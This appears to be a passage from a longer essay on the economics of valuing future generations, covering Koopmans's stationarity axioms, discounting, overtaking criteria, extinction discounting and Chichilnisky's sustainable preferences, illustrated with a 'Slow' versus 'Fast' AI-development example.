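Koopmans allowed each period's consumption to include many goods. Later work usually replaces the goods with a welfare level, as the table does. In that work, (a, x) is a stream in which the first generation has welfare a and the stream x follows, and W(x) is the number the ranking gives to x.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuity | A numerical ranking exists, and tiny changes in welfare alter it only slightly | W(xₙ) approaches W(x) when the largest welfare gap between xₙ and x shrinks to zero |
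| 2. Sensitivity | The first generation's welfare sometimes matters | W(a, x) ≠ W(b, x) for some a, b and x |
| 3a. Separability of the present | The better level for the first generation does not depend on what follows | If W(a, x) ≥ W(b, x), then W(a, y) ≥ W(b, y) |
| 3b. Separability of the future | The better future does not depend on the level of a shared first generation | If W(a, x) ≥ W(a, y), then W(b, x) ≥ W(b, y) |
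| 4. Stationarity | Placing a certain level in front of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged | For some a, W(a, x) ≥ W(a, y) exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y) |
| 5. Extremes | A best and a worst stream exist | W(worst) ≤ W(x) ≤ W(best) for every x |

Postulate 4 requires the equivalence to hold for only one level a. Postulate 3b extends the equivalence to every level, and economists now usually call the combination stationarity. For example, a planner who ranks (10, 12, 20, 20, …) above (10, 18, 18, 18, …) must also rank (12, 20, 20, …) above (18, 18, 18, …). The HET Website's online teaching page *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example that anyone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

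Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) point out in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* that postulate 5 is unnecessary if more welfare can never make a stream worse.

### The recursive form

The postulates first imply that the value of a stream depends only on the welfare of the present generation and the value of everything that follows. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) gives a short derivation. The version here assumes strong Pareto, a stronger condition than Koopmans required.

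Every stream x is exactly as good as some constant stream, by the continuity argument from the proof of Diamond's theorem. Let W(x) be the level of that constant stream, so that W(20, 20, 20, …) = 20.

Now let x′ be the part of x that begins with the second generation, and let b = W(x′). The streams x′ and (b, b, b, …) are equally good. By stationarity they remain equally good when the first generation's level x₁ goes in front of both, so x is exactly as good as (x₁, b, b, b, …). The value of x therefore depends only on x₁ and b:

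W(x) = V(x₁, W(x′))

The function V, called the aggregator, applies again to x′, and then to each later part of the stream. Suppose, for example, that V(a, b) is the average of a and b. Under Slow, the stream from the third generation onwards is worth 20. The stream from the second onwards is worth (12 + 20)/2 = 16, and the whole stream is worth (10 + 16)/2 = 13.

This aggregator is the same as discounted utilitarianism with a factor of 0.5, but others do not correspond to any fixed factor. Koopmans noted in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the record of a 1963 meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, that the discount factor along a constant stream could rise or fall with the stream's level. A planner might thus be more patient in a rich world than in a poor one. Becker and Boyd, in a survey of recursive models, say that the additive form dominates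 because it is mathematically simple, and that economists set aside the question of whether it is plausible.

### How impatience follows

Suppose that every generation lives at 20 except one, which lives at 10. The planner can choose whether the unlucky generation comes first or second:

(10, 20, 20, 20, …) or (20, 10, 20, 20, …)

Suppose the planner finds the first stream at least as good. By stationarity, putting a 20 in front of both streams preserves their ranking, so (20, 10, 20, 20, …) is at least as good as (20, 20, 10, 20, …). Repeating this step shows that the original stream (10, 20, 20, 20, …) is at least as good as every version that delays the bad generation, however long the delay.

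However, a loss that comes late enough barely lowers a stream's value under these postulates. Consider a stream with t generations at 20 and every later generation at 0. Its value rises with t and cannot exceed 20, so it approaches some limit w. By continuity, V(20, w) = w. A constant stream at w is also worth w, so V(w, w) = w. If w were below 20, strong Pareto would make V(20, w) larger than V(w, w), but both equal w. The limit is therefore 20.

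A stream with only one late generation at 10 is better still, so its value also approaches 20 as that generation moves later. If (10, 20, 20, 20, …) were at least as good as all such streams, it would be worth at least 20. But strong Pareto makes it worth less than (20, 20, 20, …), which is worth 20. The planner must therefore prefer the bad generation to come second.

This argument derives impatience without assuming it or using the looser notion of continuity that made the short proof of Diamond's theorem look circular. It also has a much less attractive consequence, which Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra prove. If two streams each settle towards some welfare level and the planner strictly prefers one, there is a finite date after which every generation in the preferred stream could fall to the lowest level, and every generation in the other rise to the highest, without changing the ranking.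 A reader who finds this unacceptable can treat the proof as a reason to reject one of its premises.

*Stationary Utility and Time Perspective* (Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson 1962, published in a journal in 1964) extended the idea of impatience from single generations to whole futures. It introduced a property called time perspective, which means that two streams become closer in value when the same generation is added to the start of both. With the averaging aggregator, for example, constant streams at 20 and 10 differ in value by 10. Adding a generation at 12 to the start of each changes their values to 16 and 11, a difference of 5. The weak form of the property requires only that, on some suitable scale of value, such a delay never increases the difference. It applies to recursive rankings in general, whether or not they are sums.

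### From the recursive form to a discounted sum

To obtain a sum, Koopmans needed a stronger separability condition, postulate 3′a. It states that the ranking of two streams that differ only in their first two generations does not depend on what follows:

W(a, b, x) ≥ W(c, d, x) exactly when W(a, b, y) ≥ W(c, d, y)

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner proof than the original. Stationarity carries the new condition from generations 1 and 2 to generations 2 and 3, then to 3 and 4, and so on. By a theorem of William Gorman, overlapping groups that are separable in this way make every group of generations separable, and the planner's ranking then has an additive form. For streams that become constant at a level c after generation T, the value is

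f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_T(x_T) + R_T(c)

where R_T(c) is the contribution of everyone after generation T.

Stationarity then links the functions. If a shared generation precedes all the streams, the planner ranks them by f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂) + … and must get the same order as from f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Two sums that always produce the same order can differ only in their unit and their zero point. Each function is therefore the same multiple β of the one before it, once the zero points are fixed. Writing u for f₁ turns the value into

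u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …

The last step is to show that β is below 1. Let R(c) be the value of a constant stream at c. Since this stream is one generation at c followed by the same stream again, R(c) = u(c) + βR(c). If β were 1, u(c) would be zero at every level and the first generation would never matter, which contradicts sensitivity. If β were above 1, R(c) = u(c)/(1 − β) would fall as u(c) rose, so a better constant stream would have a lower value. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread every day forever to cake every day forever.

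The theorem does not determine which discount factor below 1 to use. Pure rates of 0.1% and 2% a year both satisfy every postulate, but Slow is better at 0.1% and Fast is better at 2%, so a planner could accept the theorem and still not know which path to choose. The theorem also does not establish that the planner should add up welfare as originally measured, because the function u may first transform it, for instance by giving less value to additional welfare at higher levels.

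Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the original postulates also force u to be bounded, even without the postulate of best and worst streams. This matters for AI because it excludes log utility when consumption can grow without limit, and Jones's planner accepted a one-in-three risk of extinction under log utility. Their revised theorem allows unbounded utility by ranking only streams with a finite discounted value. It requires a sufficiently remote future to have little effect on the ranking, so some of the neglect of the distant future is an explicit assumption.

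### Arrow's acceptance and the replies

Arrow thought equal treatment of generations was a reasonable ethical demand, but he called Koopmans's work a "crushing answer" to the idea of a zero pure rate of time preference. He labelled it the strong argument for discounting, by which he meant essentially the conflict in Diamond's theorem. His weak argument was that equal weights require too large a sacrifice.

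Arrow illustrated the strong argument with a case of extreme sacrifice, in which the first generation should invest almost its entire income. This blurred the two arguments, because such a sacrifice is a reason to dislike equal weights but does not show that they are inconsistent.

Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern replied that the strong argument applies only if a ranking must cover every conceivable endless stream. Their equal-weight objective avoids the conflict because it applies only to futures in which the expected number of people is finite. This reply works for background dangers that humans can't control, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the extinction risk of Fast depends on the planner's choice, so the reply does not settle how to compare Fast with Slow.

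At the 1963 meeting, according to the study-week volume, Koopmans said that no utility function covering all consumption paths could be neutral about timing and also satisfy other reasonable postulates. He added that Ramsey had avoided this problem by comparing only a set of eligible paths and excluding others that were clearly inferior. The economist Tapan Mitra, quoted in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, said that Koopmans was "quite uncomfortable" with his axiomatic result.

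A discussant at the same meeting objected that the case against a zero rate depended on starting the calculation at a particular date. If time extended infinitely into the past as well as the future, a positive rate would also fail, because the weights on earlier dates would grow without limit. According to the volume, he concluded that only a zero rate would then be possible. The objection is a weak guide to policy, since a planner cannot change the past and need not include it in the calculation.

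In 2007, Arrow wrote that the case for limiting carbon dioxide to around 550 parts per million was strong enough not to depend on the pure rate. The pure rate does, however, determine the choice between Slow and Fast.

### Testing the other premises

Sensitivity looks like the safest premise. HET Website defends it on the ground that, without it, a planner might starve the first generation to death for the sake of everlasting gains. A ranking can treat generations equally and still be sensitive to each one, although the page argues that without discounting no single generation counts at all. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra point to two rankings that satisfy stationarity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. One compares undiscounted sums. The other, leximin, compares the worst-off generations and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. Both respond to a gain for any single generation, but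 they lack continuity and a numerical representation. Stationarity therefore leads to discounting only when combined with these two conditions.

*Intergenerational equity and stationarity* finds that incomplete rankings can also combine strong Pareto with forms of equal treatment stronger than finite anonymity, but that stationarity severely limits how much stronger they can be.

Weakening Pareto does not make equal treatment compatible with a stationary numerical ranking either. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra replaced strong Pareto with two requirements: lowering the first generation below an otherwise constant stream must make the stream worse, and the values of constant streams must not jump at too many welfare levels. Maximin meets both requirements and finite anonymity. But no stationary numerical ranking can meet all three if it also never penalises additional welfare. The conflict in this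 setting therefore comes from stationarity, since equal treatment is compatible with the other conditions.

The stronger separability postulate, 3′a, has an obvious practical attraction. A planner choosing between policies that affect two generations can ignore everyone else. But Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden question whether this is fair, using two comparisons:

(1, 4, 5, 5, …) with (2, 2, 5, 5, …)

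(1, 4, 2, 2, …) with (2, 2, 2, 2, …)

Someone might reasonably prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, …) in the first comparison, where both affected generations are poorer than their successors, but reject (1, 4, 2, 2, …), which makes the worst-off generation poorer to benefit one that becomes the best-off. Together, these judgements violate Postulate 3′a. Dropping the postulate preserves the recursive form and allows criteria that protect poorer future generations.

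### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Stationarity can seem to be a requirement of rationality because people confuse it with sticking to a good plan. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra separate three conditions. Stationarity concerns rankings made at a single date. Time invariance requires planners at different dates to use the same rule, counting time from their own date. Time consistency requires a later planner to agree with an earlier one's ranking of the remaining options. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

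Suppose one project would add 10 units to generation 2 and an alternative would add 15 to generation 3. The planner in generation 1 gives the first three generations weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, with each later weight a fifth lower than the one before. The gain of 10 counts for 5 and the gain of 15 counts for 6, so the planner prefers the later project. But if both gains came one generation earlier, the planner would compare 10 with 7.5 and prefer the sooner project. This reversal violates stationarity before any later planner has made a decision.

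What happens next depends on the rule that generation 2 uses.

| Rule for generations 1 and 2 | Stationarity | Time invariance | Time consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use weights 1, 0.5, 0.4, …, counted from their own date | No | Yes | No |
| Generation 2 keeps the weights 0.5, 0.4, … that generation 1 assigned | No | No | Yes |
| Generation 1 discounts by 0.9 and generation 2 by 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
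| Both discount by 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stationarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a planner's successors to carry out the plan.

If a planner's rule is not stationary, staying consistent means letting the rule change over time. A maximin planner, for instance, would have to keep counting generations that have already died. Once one of those generations had lived worse than anyone in the future would, the planner would judge all futures equally good. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra suggest that a rational planner can instead keep the rule time-invariant, anticipate later disagreement and choose the best plan that successors will follow.

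In a standard growth model, rank-discounted utilitarianism permits an outcome in which each generation runs down the capital stock because it expects all later generations to do the same. No single generation can prevent the eventual collapse, so the criterion treats all of that generation's choices as equally bad. A much better plan is also time-consistent, but something has to lead the generations to coordinate on it.

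### A generation that faces an exceptional extinction risk

The case for stationarity is weaker when the risk of extinction changes over time. The argument for this extends the distinctions above but does not come from the economists cited, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose AI development in generation 1 has a 10% chance of leaving no successors, and each later generation has a 1% chance of being the last. A planner who weights generations solely by their probability of existing assigns weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.891 to the first three generations.

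Suppose a project takes 0.95 units from generation 2 and gives one unit to generation 3. Judged from the start, the expected loss is 0.855 and the expected gain is 0.891, so the project is worthwhile. If it happened one generation earlier, generation 1 would lose 0.95 units for an expected gain of only 0.9, and the project would not be worthwhile. The planner therefore violates stationarity, even though the planner does not weight anyone who exists by date of birth.

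The planners' decisions are also consistent over time. If generation 2 exists, its planner compares a loss of 0.95 with an expected gain of 0.99 and reaches the same decision as generation 1's planner. The two planners use different weights because the danger has changed, so their preferences violate time invariance as well as stationarity.

A defender of Koopmans can answer that his postulates rank streams without risk, while in this example moving a project to another date changes the risk. One can describe the possible outcomes and their probabilities separately, and impose stationarity only on the evaluation of welfare. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to uncertain outcomes and obtained stronger results about the form of utility and impatience than are available under certainty.

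This answer keeps stationarity as a condition on how to value welfare, but extinction risk is no longer a reason for a constant discount factor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which the hazard can rise and then fall, would produce uneven weights for the same reason. In the illustrative case, a constant factor of 0.9 would match the danger facing generation 2, but it would give the tenth generation after the present a weight of 0.35 when that generation has a 0.82 chance of existing.

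## Summing without discounting: overtaking and extinction discounting

Koopmans's postulates lead to discounting only for rankings that are continuous and have a numerical representation. A planner who gives up both properties can weigh all generations equally and still compare many infinite streams of welfare, by adding up each stream from the first generation onwards and checking which total stays higher as the horizon lengthens. If extinction is likely enough, the planner can instead compare expected undiscounted totals.

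### Comparing running totals

The running total of a stream after T generations is x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T. In 1965 the growth theorists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker independently proposed ranking endless streams by their running totals, and David Gale and William Brock developed the idea over the next five years. Economists now distinguish two versions. Under the overtaking criterion, as Ord defines it in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), stream x is better than stream y if, after some date, the running total of x is always higher. Under the catching-up criterion, x is at least as good as y if, after some date, the running total of x is never lower.

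Both versions can compare streams with infinite totals. A welfare of 20 forever beats a welfare of 19 forever because its running total is T units ahead after T generations. Both also satisfy finite anonymity, because swapping finitely many generations does not change the running total once the sum includes all of them, and strong Pareto, because a gain for a single generation produces a permanent lead.

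The versions differ in how they handle ties. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has running totals of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …, while (0, 1, 0, 1, …) has 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The first is ahead after every odd-numbered generation and tied after every even-numbered one. Overtaking leaves the two streams unranked because the ties never stop. Catching up ranks the first stream higher because it is never behind and repeatedly pulls ahead.

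This verdict is hard to defend as equal treatment, because the first stream's only advantage is that each unit arrives one generation sooner. Both criteria violate permutation invariance, the impartiality condition that Goodman and Lederman defend.

A third version, fixed-step catching up, compares the totals only after every k generations, for some fixed k. With k = 2, it ranks the two alternating streams as equally good. But it violates stationarity, as the streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) show. The stream with the higher total changes every generation, so overtaking and catching up do not rank this pair. The fixed-step version with k = 2 ranks the second stream higher because its total is one unit ahead at every even date. If a generation with zero welfare is added to the start of both streams, the first stream is ahead at every even date, and the ranking reverses. Ordinary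 catching up satisfies stationarity because a shared first generation adds the same amount to both totals.

### The axioms behind the criteria

Leximin satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so these two conditions do not require a planner to add up welfare. A further condition, one-generation additivity, rules leximin out. As defined in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, it requires that changing one generation's welfare by the same amount in two streams leave their ranking unchanged.

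Suppose two streams begin with (10, 12) and (9, 13) and are identical afterwards. Lowering the second generation by 3 in both gives (10, 9) and (9, 10), which are equally good by finite anonymity. Restoring the 3 units preserves the ranking, so the original streams are equally good too. The same steps work for any transfer between two generations, so a unit of welfare counts equally whoever receives it. Together with strong Pareto, this implies that when two streams differ in only finitely many generations, the one with the higher total over those generations is better.

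An egalitarian would object to the step of lowering the second generation's level. The gap between 10 and 12 is smaller than the gap between 9 and 13, but after the change both pairs have the same gap. Under one-generation additivity, then, only the size of gains and losses matters, and badly off generations can't be given any priority.

Comparing streams that differ in infinitely many generations requires another axiom. Fleurbaey and Michel proposed a consistency condition that replaces everything after generation T in both streams with the same continuation. If x is at least as good as y after this replacement for every sufficiently late T, then the original x must be at least as good as the original y. The modified streams differ in only finitely many generations, so their totals through T decide the comparison. Any ranking that satisfies all these axioms must therefore place x at least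 as high as y whenever the catching-up criterion does.

A strict ranking requires a stronger consistency condition. If the condition makes x strictly better whenever x leads at every late date, the result is overtaking. If it also makes x strictly better when x keeps regaining the lead and never falls behind, the result is catching up. As Goodman and Lederman point out, these arguments identify the smallest ranking that satisfies the axioms. Larger rankings may also satisfy them, so when overtaking does not rank a pair, the axioms leave the comparison open, and a planner may add a further principle to decide it.

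Even when overtaking ranks the available plans, there may be no best one. Gale gave the example of a cake of fixed size that all generations must share. Suppose a generation's welfare is the square root of its share. Total welfare is then 1 if one generation eats the whole cake, 2 if four share it equally, and 10 if a hundred do. Dividing the cake equally among more generations always raises the total, but dividing it equally among infinitely many gives each of them nothing. Any plan that uses the cake gives some later generation less than an earlier one. Moving a little cake from the earlier to the later would raise the total, so every plan is worse than some other plan.

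### Slow and Fast under overtaking

The calculations for Slow and Fast, here and later, are illustrative. With non-existence again counted as 0, the running totals of expected welfare in the worked example are as follows.

| Generations counted | Slow | Fast | Lead of Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| 5 | 82 | 84 | 2 |
| 6 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
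| 7 | 122 | 120 | −2 |
| 10 | 182 | 174 | −8 |

Slow leads from the seventh generation on, so overtaking ranks it higher. Goodman and Lederman's order-independent ranking also places Slow higher, because the gains from Fast total 8 units in any order and the losses have no limit.

This verdict holds because Slow consists of a generation at 10 followed by the stream that Fast produces if humanity survives: 12, 20, 20 and so on. Delaying that stream by one generation lowers the total by 10 units, whereas extinction loses 20 units in almost every later generation, without end. Any positive probability of extinction therefore eventually outweighs the loss from delay. If the risk under Fast were one in a million, Slow would move ahead only after 500,001 generations, or about 15 million years, but overtaking would still rank it higher.

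The delay loses a fixed amount of welfare only because welfare levels off at 20. Ord gives the example of a stream that rises forever, (1, 2, 3, …). Adding a generation with zero welfare at the start turns it into (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which leaves every generation one unit worse off. If welfare grew by a constant percentage forever, a one-generation delay would lower every later generation's welfare by the same proportion, and a 10% extinction risk would be worth taking to avoid the delay once growth exceeded about 11% per generation, or 0.35% a year. This growth has to be in welfare. Consumption could grow much faster without making the risk worth taking if its value to people approached a ceiling.

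In the variant of the example, where Slow also ends after the present generation with probability q, the verdict depends on q.

| Extinction probability under Slow | Lead of Fast after two generations | Verdict of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 | Slow, ahead from generation 11 |
| 9.9% | 9.19 | Slow, ahead from generation 462 |
| 10% | 9.2 | Fast, with a constant lead |
| 10.1% | 9.21 | Fast, with a growing lead |

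Overtaking favors the path with the lower total extinction probability, and nearer gains matter only when the two probabilities are equal. When q is 9.9%, Slow takes almost 14,000 years to move ahead, yet overtaking ranks it higher because of a difference in risk that no forecaster could measure. By contrast, a discounted utilitarian with a pure rate of 0.1% a year switches to Fast once q exceeds 8.6%.

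This simple rule holds only because both paths lead to the same welfare level for survivors. If Fast eventually gave every surviving generation more than 22.2 units, its expected welfare would exceed 20, and it would overtake even a perfectly safe Slow. When the levels differ, the planner has to compare each path's probability of long-run survival multiplied by its survivors' welfare.

### From outcomes to expected welfare

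All these comparisons average each generation's welfare over the possible outcomes before adding up the generations. Overtaking does not justify this step, since its definition covers only streams without risk. Applying it to each outcome separately does not rank Fast and Slow in the original example. If humanity survives, Fast ends up 10 units ahead forever. If humanity dies out, Slow overtakes Fast in the second generation, and its lead then grows without limit. Neither path is better in both cases, and the criterion provides no way to weigh Fast's permanent lead of 10 against Slow's growing lead.

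Ord provides such a scale using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) is worth ω, an infinite quantity. Doubling the stream gives 2ω, and removing one unit from the original gives ω − 1. Slow is worth 20ω − 18. Fast is worth 20ω − 8 if humanity survives and 12 if it does not, so its expected value is 18ω − 6. Slow is ahead by 2ω − 12, which agrees with the running totals.

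The method makes risky prospects comparable, but the values of some streams depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the numbers, and nobody can fully specify this choice. Ord shows that a planner who accepts only the comparisons that hold for every such choice ranks streams exactly as overtaking does.

### The long-run average

The long-run average, or Cesàro average, divides the running total by the number of generations and takes the limit as that number grows. It is 20 for Slow and 18 for Fast, so this criterion also favours Slow. In the variant where both paths carry a 10% risk, however, both averages are 18, so the paths rank equally under this criterion even though Fast remains 9.2 units ahead forever.

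No finite gain or loss changes the average, because dividing a fixed amount by an ever larger number of generations brings it towards zero. If the first thousand generations fell from 20 to 0 and all later ones stayed at 20, the stream's value would still be 20. This makes the criterion a poor guide for policies whose effects eventually end. However, it is continuous and ranks every pair of streams whose averages exist.

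*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* shows that, for streams with an average, this criterion is the only one that satisfies finite anonymity, continuity, one-generation additivity, uniform Pareto and mean consistency. Uniform Pareto replaces strong Pareto, and makes a stream strictly better only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Mean consistency replaces a condition of Fleurbaey and Michel that gives two shortened streams the same continuation. It continues each shortened stream with its own average instead. The change is necessary because, under a ranking that ignores finitely many generations, any two streams with the same continuation are equally good, so the older condition would make all streams equally good.

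The average is also a limit of discounted utilitarianism. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − β makes a constant stream at 20 worth exactly 20, and as β approaches 1, the scaled sum approaches the average wherever one exists. This scaling removes finite differences in the limit. With equal 10% risks, Fast is better by 2 + 7.2β units at every discount factor below 1. This difference approaches 9.2 as β approaches 1, but it approaches zero when multiplied by 1 − β. Letting the pure rate of time preference fall to zero can therefore support a preference for Fast, if one uses the rankings at positive rates, or indifference, if one uses the limit of the scaled values.

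Some streams have no long-run average. If welfare is 1 for one generation, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, the running average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. Explicit extensions of the criterion can rank such streams, for example by using the lowest value that the scaled discounted sum keeps returning to as β approaches 1. If one-generation additivity is strengthened to cover adding any stream to both streams being compared, the known proof that such a criterion exists uses the Axiom of Choice, and whether another proof could avoid it is an open question.

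### Extinction discounting

The difficulties so far come from futures that might never end. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) avoid them by assuming that background dangers will eventually end human history, and they weight each generation by the probability that it will exist.

The argument for these weights uses the original position, a thought experiment in which a person chooses policies without knowing which member of society they will be. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being each person. This is impossible with infinitely many people, since equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 and equal zero probabilities would add up to 0. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead equalise the chances conditional on a person's generation coming into existence.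 If generation t exists with probability σₜ and has nₜ members, the chance of being any one of them is proportional to σₜ. These chances can add up to 1 only if

σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …

is finite. This sum is the expected number of people who will ever live. Two other conditions ensure that expected welfare is finite as well. Utility must have an upper and a lower bound, and non-existence must have a single fixed utility, which the paper sets to zero. With generations of equal size, the planner then maximises σ₁u₁ + σ₂u₂ + σ₃u₃ and so on.

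Extinction discounting still treats generations equally, because the discounted sum is the expected value of an undiscounted total. Suppose that history ends after the first generation with probability one half and after the second otherwise. Total welfare is then either u₁ or u₁ + u₂, so the expected total is u₁ + ½u₂. The second generation's welfare has half the weight in this formula because that generation has only a one-half chance of existing, and its welfare counts in full if it does exist.

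Extinction discounting usually agrees with overtaking applied to expected welfare. If two plans have finite and different expected totals, their running totals approach those values and eventually stay in the same order. The two methods differ in that a finite total has a definite size and often allows a best plan. In Gale's example, with an extinction hazard of 1% per generation, the best plan gives the first generation about 2% of the cake and each later generation about 2% less than the one before.

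The expected number of people may still be infinite. With a constant hazard of h per generation and population growth of n per generation, the sum is finite only if (1 − h)(1 + n) is below 1. The natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year by the estimate quoted earlier, so permanent population growth of slightly more than 0.0001% a year could make the sum infinite. Ord also warns that uncertainty about a constant hazard can make humanity's expected duration infinite even if extinction is certain.

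To see why, suppose that the hazard per generation is equally likely to take any value between 0 and K. Given a hazard of h, the expected number of generations is 1/h. The hazard has a one-half chance of lying between K/2 and K. In that range, history lasts at least 1/K generations on average, which contributes at least 1/(2K) to the overall expectation. The hazard has a one-quarter chance of lying between K/4 and K/2, where history lasts at least 2/K generations on average, which again contributes at least 1/(2K). Every further halving of the hazard adds the same minimum amount, so the expectation is infinite. A planner must therefore either rule out hazards below some positive level or return to comparing running totals.

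### A hazard shared by both paths

Suppose that Slow and Fast face the same background hazard in every generation, in addition to the single 10% risk under Fast. If s is the chance of surviving the background hazard for one generation, the expected advantage of Fast is

2 + 6s − 2s²/(1 − s)

This is the formula from the first section, with s in place of the discount factor β. A common hazard acts exactly like a discount factor, even for a planner who gives equal weight to everyone who lives.

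| Background hazard per generation | Equivalent pure rate per year | Lead of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0034% (natural estimate) | 0.0001% | −58,000 |
| 1% | 0.03% | −188 |
| 5% | 0.17% | −28.4 |
| 10% | 0.35% | −8.8 |
| 19.1% | 0.71% | 0 |
| 30% | 1.19% | 2.9 |

Slow is better only if the background hazard is below about 19% per generation. A planner who chose Fast on these grounds would have to believe that dangers neither path affects are more likely than not to wipe out humanity within the next century. Under discounted utilitarianism, the same choice required only moderate impatience. Extinction discounting therefore turns a dispute about values into one about probabilities, which evidence can at least inform.

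### A hazard that depends on the choice

The criterion of Chichilnisky and colleagues covers only background dangers, which are the same under every policy. The calculation above extends it to the 10% risk under Fast by giving each path its own survival probabilities. The third generation's weight is s² under Slow and 0.9s² under Fast, so no single discount factor can represent both.

The extension makes the utility of non-existence much more important. When all policies have the same survival probabilities, adding 5 units to the welfare of every generation that exists raises every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the ranking does not depend on where zero is set. If the choice affects survival, however, the same addition raises the total more for Slow, because more generations are expected to live, so setting non-existence at zero becomes a substantive judgement about the value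 of additional lives.

The ranking also depends on the planner treating the risk from AI as a result of choosing Fast, rather than as a fact about the world. If the planner applied the 10% risk to both paths, Fast would come out 9.2 units ahead with no background hazard. Applying the risk only to Fast reverses the ranking.

This distinction also limits a result in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). In the paper's model, each person faces a risk of dying, and humanity faces a separate, constant risk of extinction. A selfish person discounts for both risks in the same way. Someone who cares about their descendants can disregard individual mortality if births replace deaths, because their descendants will enjoy whatever they do not live to enjoy. They still discount for extinction risk, since no number of children protects against it, and with a constant population this is their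 only reason to discount. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

The worked example reproduces this paradox for a background hazard. If the hazard rises from 10% to 25% per generation, Slow goes from leading Fast by 8.8 units to trailing it by 2, so greater danger makes caution less attractive. If the risk attached to Fast rises instead, Slow becomes more attractive. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge such an exception for interventions that people believe will reduce the extinction risk itself, and mention pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities as a possible example.

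Even then, the value of an intervention depends on the danger that remains afterwards. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 20 and faces the same hazard h, so the expected total is 20/h. Halving the hazard for one generation raises the chance of reaching the rest of the future by h/2, so the gain is h/2 × 20/h, or 10 units. That is half of one generation's welfare, whether the hazard is 1% or 10%, because a higher hazard makes the reduction in risk larger but the future it protects shorter, and the two effects cancel.

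The case for caution is much stronger if the present danger is exceptional. The single 10% risk under Fast lowers expected value by 198 units when the later hazard is 1% per generation, but by only 18 units when it is 10%. The benefit of arriving one generation sooner is between 9 and 10 units in both cases.

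## Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences

Discounted utilitarianism can give the distant future almost no weight, while overtaking can let it outweigh any finite loss to people alive today. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), written before her work on extinction discounting, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed two axioms to avoid both extremes. Under them, neither the present nor the future may dictate the ranking. The criterion she derived adds a separate term for the long run to a weighted sum over generations.

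### The two dictatorships

A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if changes to the welfare of sufficiently distant generations never alter a strict ranking. More exactly, whenever a welfare stream x ranks above another stream y, there is some generation N, which may depend on x and y, such that x still ranks above y however we change the welfare of later generations in both streams.

Discounted utilitarianism fits this definition. The weights of all generations after N add up to β^N/(1 − β), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If welfare has a ceiling, then for a large enough N, no change after N can reverse the ranking of the two streams.

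For Slow and Fast at 2% a year, with welfare limited to the range from 0 to 20, this happens after four generations. Fast gains a lead of 4.36 discounted units over those 120 years, while a welfare of 20 for every later generation is worth 4.02. Fast would therefore rank above Slow even if Fast led to certain extinction after the fourth generation and Slow gave every later generation a welfare of 20. All calculations on the worked example are illustrative.

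*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* repeats a common complaint that discounting gives future generations too little weight even when the discount factor is close to 1. Chichilnisky's definition makes this complaint precise, because raising the discount factor postpones the cut-off date N but never removes it. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra derived a similar date from Koopmans's postulates.

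A dictatorship of the future is the reverse case, in which no change to finitely many early generations alters a strict ranking. The long-run average has this defect because a finite loss does not change it. So does the lower limit, or lim inf, which ranks streams by the lowest level that welfare keeps approaching, however far into the future one looks.

### Which criteria fail, and why

Chichilnisky calls a ranking a sustainable preference if it avoids both dictatorships, satisfies strong Pareto and assigns a number to every bounded stream, which also makes it complete. In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), Chichilnisky compared the criteria then in use with this definition and concluded that none met it.

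| Criterion | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | Dictatorship of the present |
| Long-run average | Dictatorship of the future, and incomplete |
| Lower limit | Dictatorship of the future |
| Overtaking | Incomplete, with no numerical representation |
| Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss | Incomplete |
| Maximin | Insensitive to gains for most generations |
| Time until basic needs are met for good | Insensitive to gains for most generations |

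Ramsey's criterion fails because the shortfall from Bliss can be infinite even when welfare approaches Bliss. If successive generations fall short by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the shortfalls add up to infinity, and the criterion can't compare two such welfare streams. Chichilnisky herself proposed the basic-needs criterion in the 1970s.

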